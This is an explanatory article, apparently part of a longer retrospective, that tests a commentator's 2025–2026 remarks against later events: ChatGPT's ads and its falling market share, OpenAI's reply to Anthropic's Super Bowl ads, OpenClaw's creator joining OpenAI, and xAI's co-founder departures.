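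OpenAI opened a self-service system for advertisers on 5 May. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reports that by mid-June OpenAI was also showing ads in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Robinson's employer, the marketing company Evertune, found ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) gives a figure of about 26%. The two companies probably used different prompts and dates, and Seer Interactive saw the proportion rise significantly within about two weeks in July.

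Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, also has the most consistent market share figures. It measures each chatbot's share of worldwide visits to generative AI websites. The December figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in*, and the spring figure from its *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s AI traffic lead narrows as Gemini gains share* covers January, Aigazine covers February, and PPC Land covers June 2025 and May 2026.

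| Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Ads in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 87.2% | 5.4% | – | None |
| June 2025 | 76.4% | 8.9% | 1.6% | None |
| 25 December 2025 | 68.0% | 18.2% | about 2% | None |
| Mid-January 2026 | 64.6% | 22% | about 2% | OpenAI announces the plan |
| February 2026 | 61.7% | 24.4% | over 3% | US test starts on the 9th |
| Spring 2026 | 53.7% | 26.7% | nearly 8% | US test continues |
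| 26 May 2026 | 52.7% | 27.3% | 8.9% | Wider rollout begins |

ChatGPT's decline did speed up after OpenAI announced the ads. It lost 11.9 points between the announcement and 26 May, or about 2.8 points a month, compared with 1.6 points a month in 2025.

But the timing suggests that advertising wasn't the main cause. ChatGPT's share fell by 3.4 points in the three weeks before the announcement. It had lost another 2.9 points by the February reading, when the ads had been running for at most three weeks. The figures are also worldwide, while only some American users saw ads before the wider rollout in May.

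Most of the extra loss went to Claude. Gemini gained a little over one point a month in 2025 and about the same after the announcement. Claude had barely grown in the second half of 2025, but gained about seven points between mid-January and late May. Similarweb attributes Claude's growth to developers and power users who deliberately chose it. Many of them pay for ad-free ChatGPT plans, so they are unlikely to have left because of ads. However, Anthropic was promoting Claude as ad-free at the time, and some people may have switched for that reason. The traffic figures don't distinguish between the two groups.

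Claude's growth continued after the last of these readings. In September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* that 45% of new users were still using Claude's website after six months, up from 25%. Keeping more of its new users can help Claude take share from ChatGPT whether or not ChatGPT carries ads.

On this measure, De Kraker's prediction had not come true by late May. Even if ads caused the whole 11.9-point loss, it was smaller than the 19.2 points of share ChatGPT lost in 2025, when Gemini gained 12.8. But ads became more common after May, so their effect may have come later.

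### More users, smaller share

ChatGPT's audience grew while its share fell. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion in September 2026.

Both things can happen because share depends on the size of the whole market. Suppose AI websites receive 100 visits and 76 of them go to ChatGPT. If the total grows to 143 and ChatGPT still gets 76, its share drops to 53%. This is close to what happened, since Similarweb found that ChatGPT's visits stayed roughly flat while visits to the whole category grew quickly.

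Website visit counts also exclude people who use the app. Similarweb reports solid growth for ChatGPT's app in the United States, but its share of the app market has fallen too. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, cites figures from the app tracker Apptopia that show a drop from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, all of it before the first ad.

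A proper test of De Kraker's idea would compare people who saw ads with similar people who did not, such as free users in the United States and in a country without ads, before and after 9 February. If the Americans left at a higher rate, advertising would be a likely cause. OpenAI could run this comparison, but outsiders have only rough substitutes, such as traffic figures. *The big winners and losers in U.S. website traffic* (Jarboe, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's American traffic grew 48% in a year. Ads had been running longest in the United States, so they evidently did not drive people away in large numbers, although traffic might have grown more without them.

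### OpenAI's communication

In February, during a dispute over Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, De Kraker wrote that OpenAI was strong in technology but often poor at communication. The commercials mocked chatbots that slip a sales pitch into personal advice, and promised that Claude would not carry ads. Altman replied on X that they were funny but dishonest, because OpenAI would never run ads like that. He also said Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people.

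Altman had a good answer on the main point. In the test that began the day after the game, ads were separate from ChatGPT's answers, unlike those in the commercials. But his attack on Anthropic's customers distracted from that answer and probably drew more attention to the commercials, which supports De Kraker's criticism.

OpenAI's later statements were vague on the same point. In *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*, OpenAI wrote that it plans to let businesses interact with consumers "in more native ways in ChatGPT". This could mean a better product listing or a sponsored conversation. A sponsored conversation would be closer to what Anthropic had mocked.

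Two examples are not enough to show that OpenAI "often" communicates badly. The other half of De Kraker's remark is easier to support, because OpenAI's models were still near the top of coding tests in late 2026.

### Anthropic and OpenClaw's creator

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, joined OpenAI in February 2026. De Kraker asked whether Anthropic regretted not recruiting him, but acknowledged that it might not. The project was originally called Clawdbot, a play on "Claude", and Steinberger renamed it after Anthropic objected.

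Anthropic's leaders may have regretted it, but their later decisions suggest that they didn't think they needed OpenClaw's author. The company soon added scheduled tasks to its own agent, and its April change to subscriptions was a sign that it saw heavy OpenClaw use as a cost. OpenClaw also remained open source, so Anthropic could study the code without employing him.

Steinberger might still have helped Anthropic build a better agent, or build one sooner. Claude's growth that spring does not rule this out.

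### Departures and overwork at xAI

On 11 February, De Kraker commented on a series of departures from xAI and warned about overwork. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two co-founders and at least six other researchers had left within a few weeks. Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, announced his exit on 9 February, and Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, announced his the next day. Researchers often move between AI companies, but Nolan considered the number leaving xAI unusual.

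Six of Musk's eleven co-founders had now left. (Some reports count twelve because they include Musk.) The other five left within the next seven weeks, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). The last two were Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and Ross Nordeen, a close aide to Musk, who reportedly left on 27 March.

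Overwork was probably one cause. In The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up*, insiders blame burnout and Musk's management style. Managers from Tesla and SpaceX had reportedly come in to audit teams and identify weak performers, which probably added to the pressure.

Former employees gave other reasons for leaving in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Some were disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and the company's lack of safety standards, and others complained that xAI was only catching up with its rivals. Several used money from the SpaceX merger to start their own companies. Musk said some of those who left were dismissed in a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". These accounts don't show how many people left mainly because of overwork.

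The same article quotes the remark "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants," which resembles De Kraker's account of why he resigned. The complaint was anonymous and came a year later, so it cannot confirm what happened to him, but it makes his description of the company more believable.

De Kraker deserves little credit for foresight, because more than half of xAI's co-founders had already left when he commented. Despite their departure, xAI had narrowed Grok's gap with its rivals by August.

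### Google

In February 2025, De Kraker expected Gemini 2.0 Pro to move up his coding list. His accessible posts do not assess Google after that. Gemini's share of the chatbot market rose by 18.4 percentage points in the year to May 2026, the largest gain of any product. Similarweb attributes much of this to Google's ability to promote Gemini through Search, Android and its office software. De Kraker's forecast was about how well the model wrote code, so Gemini's popularity is not evidence that he was right.
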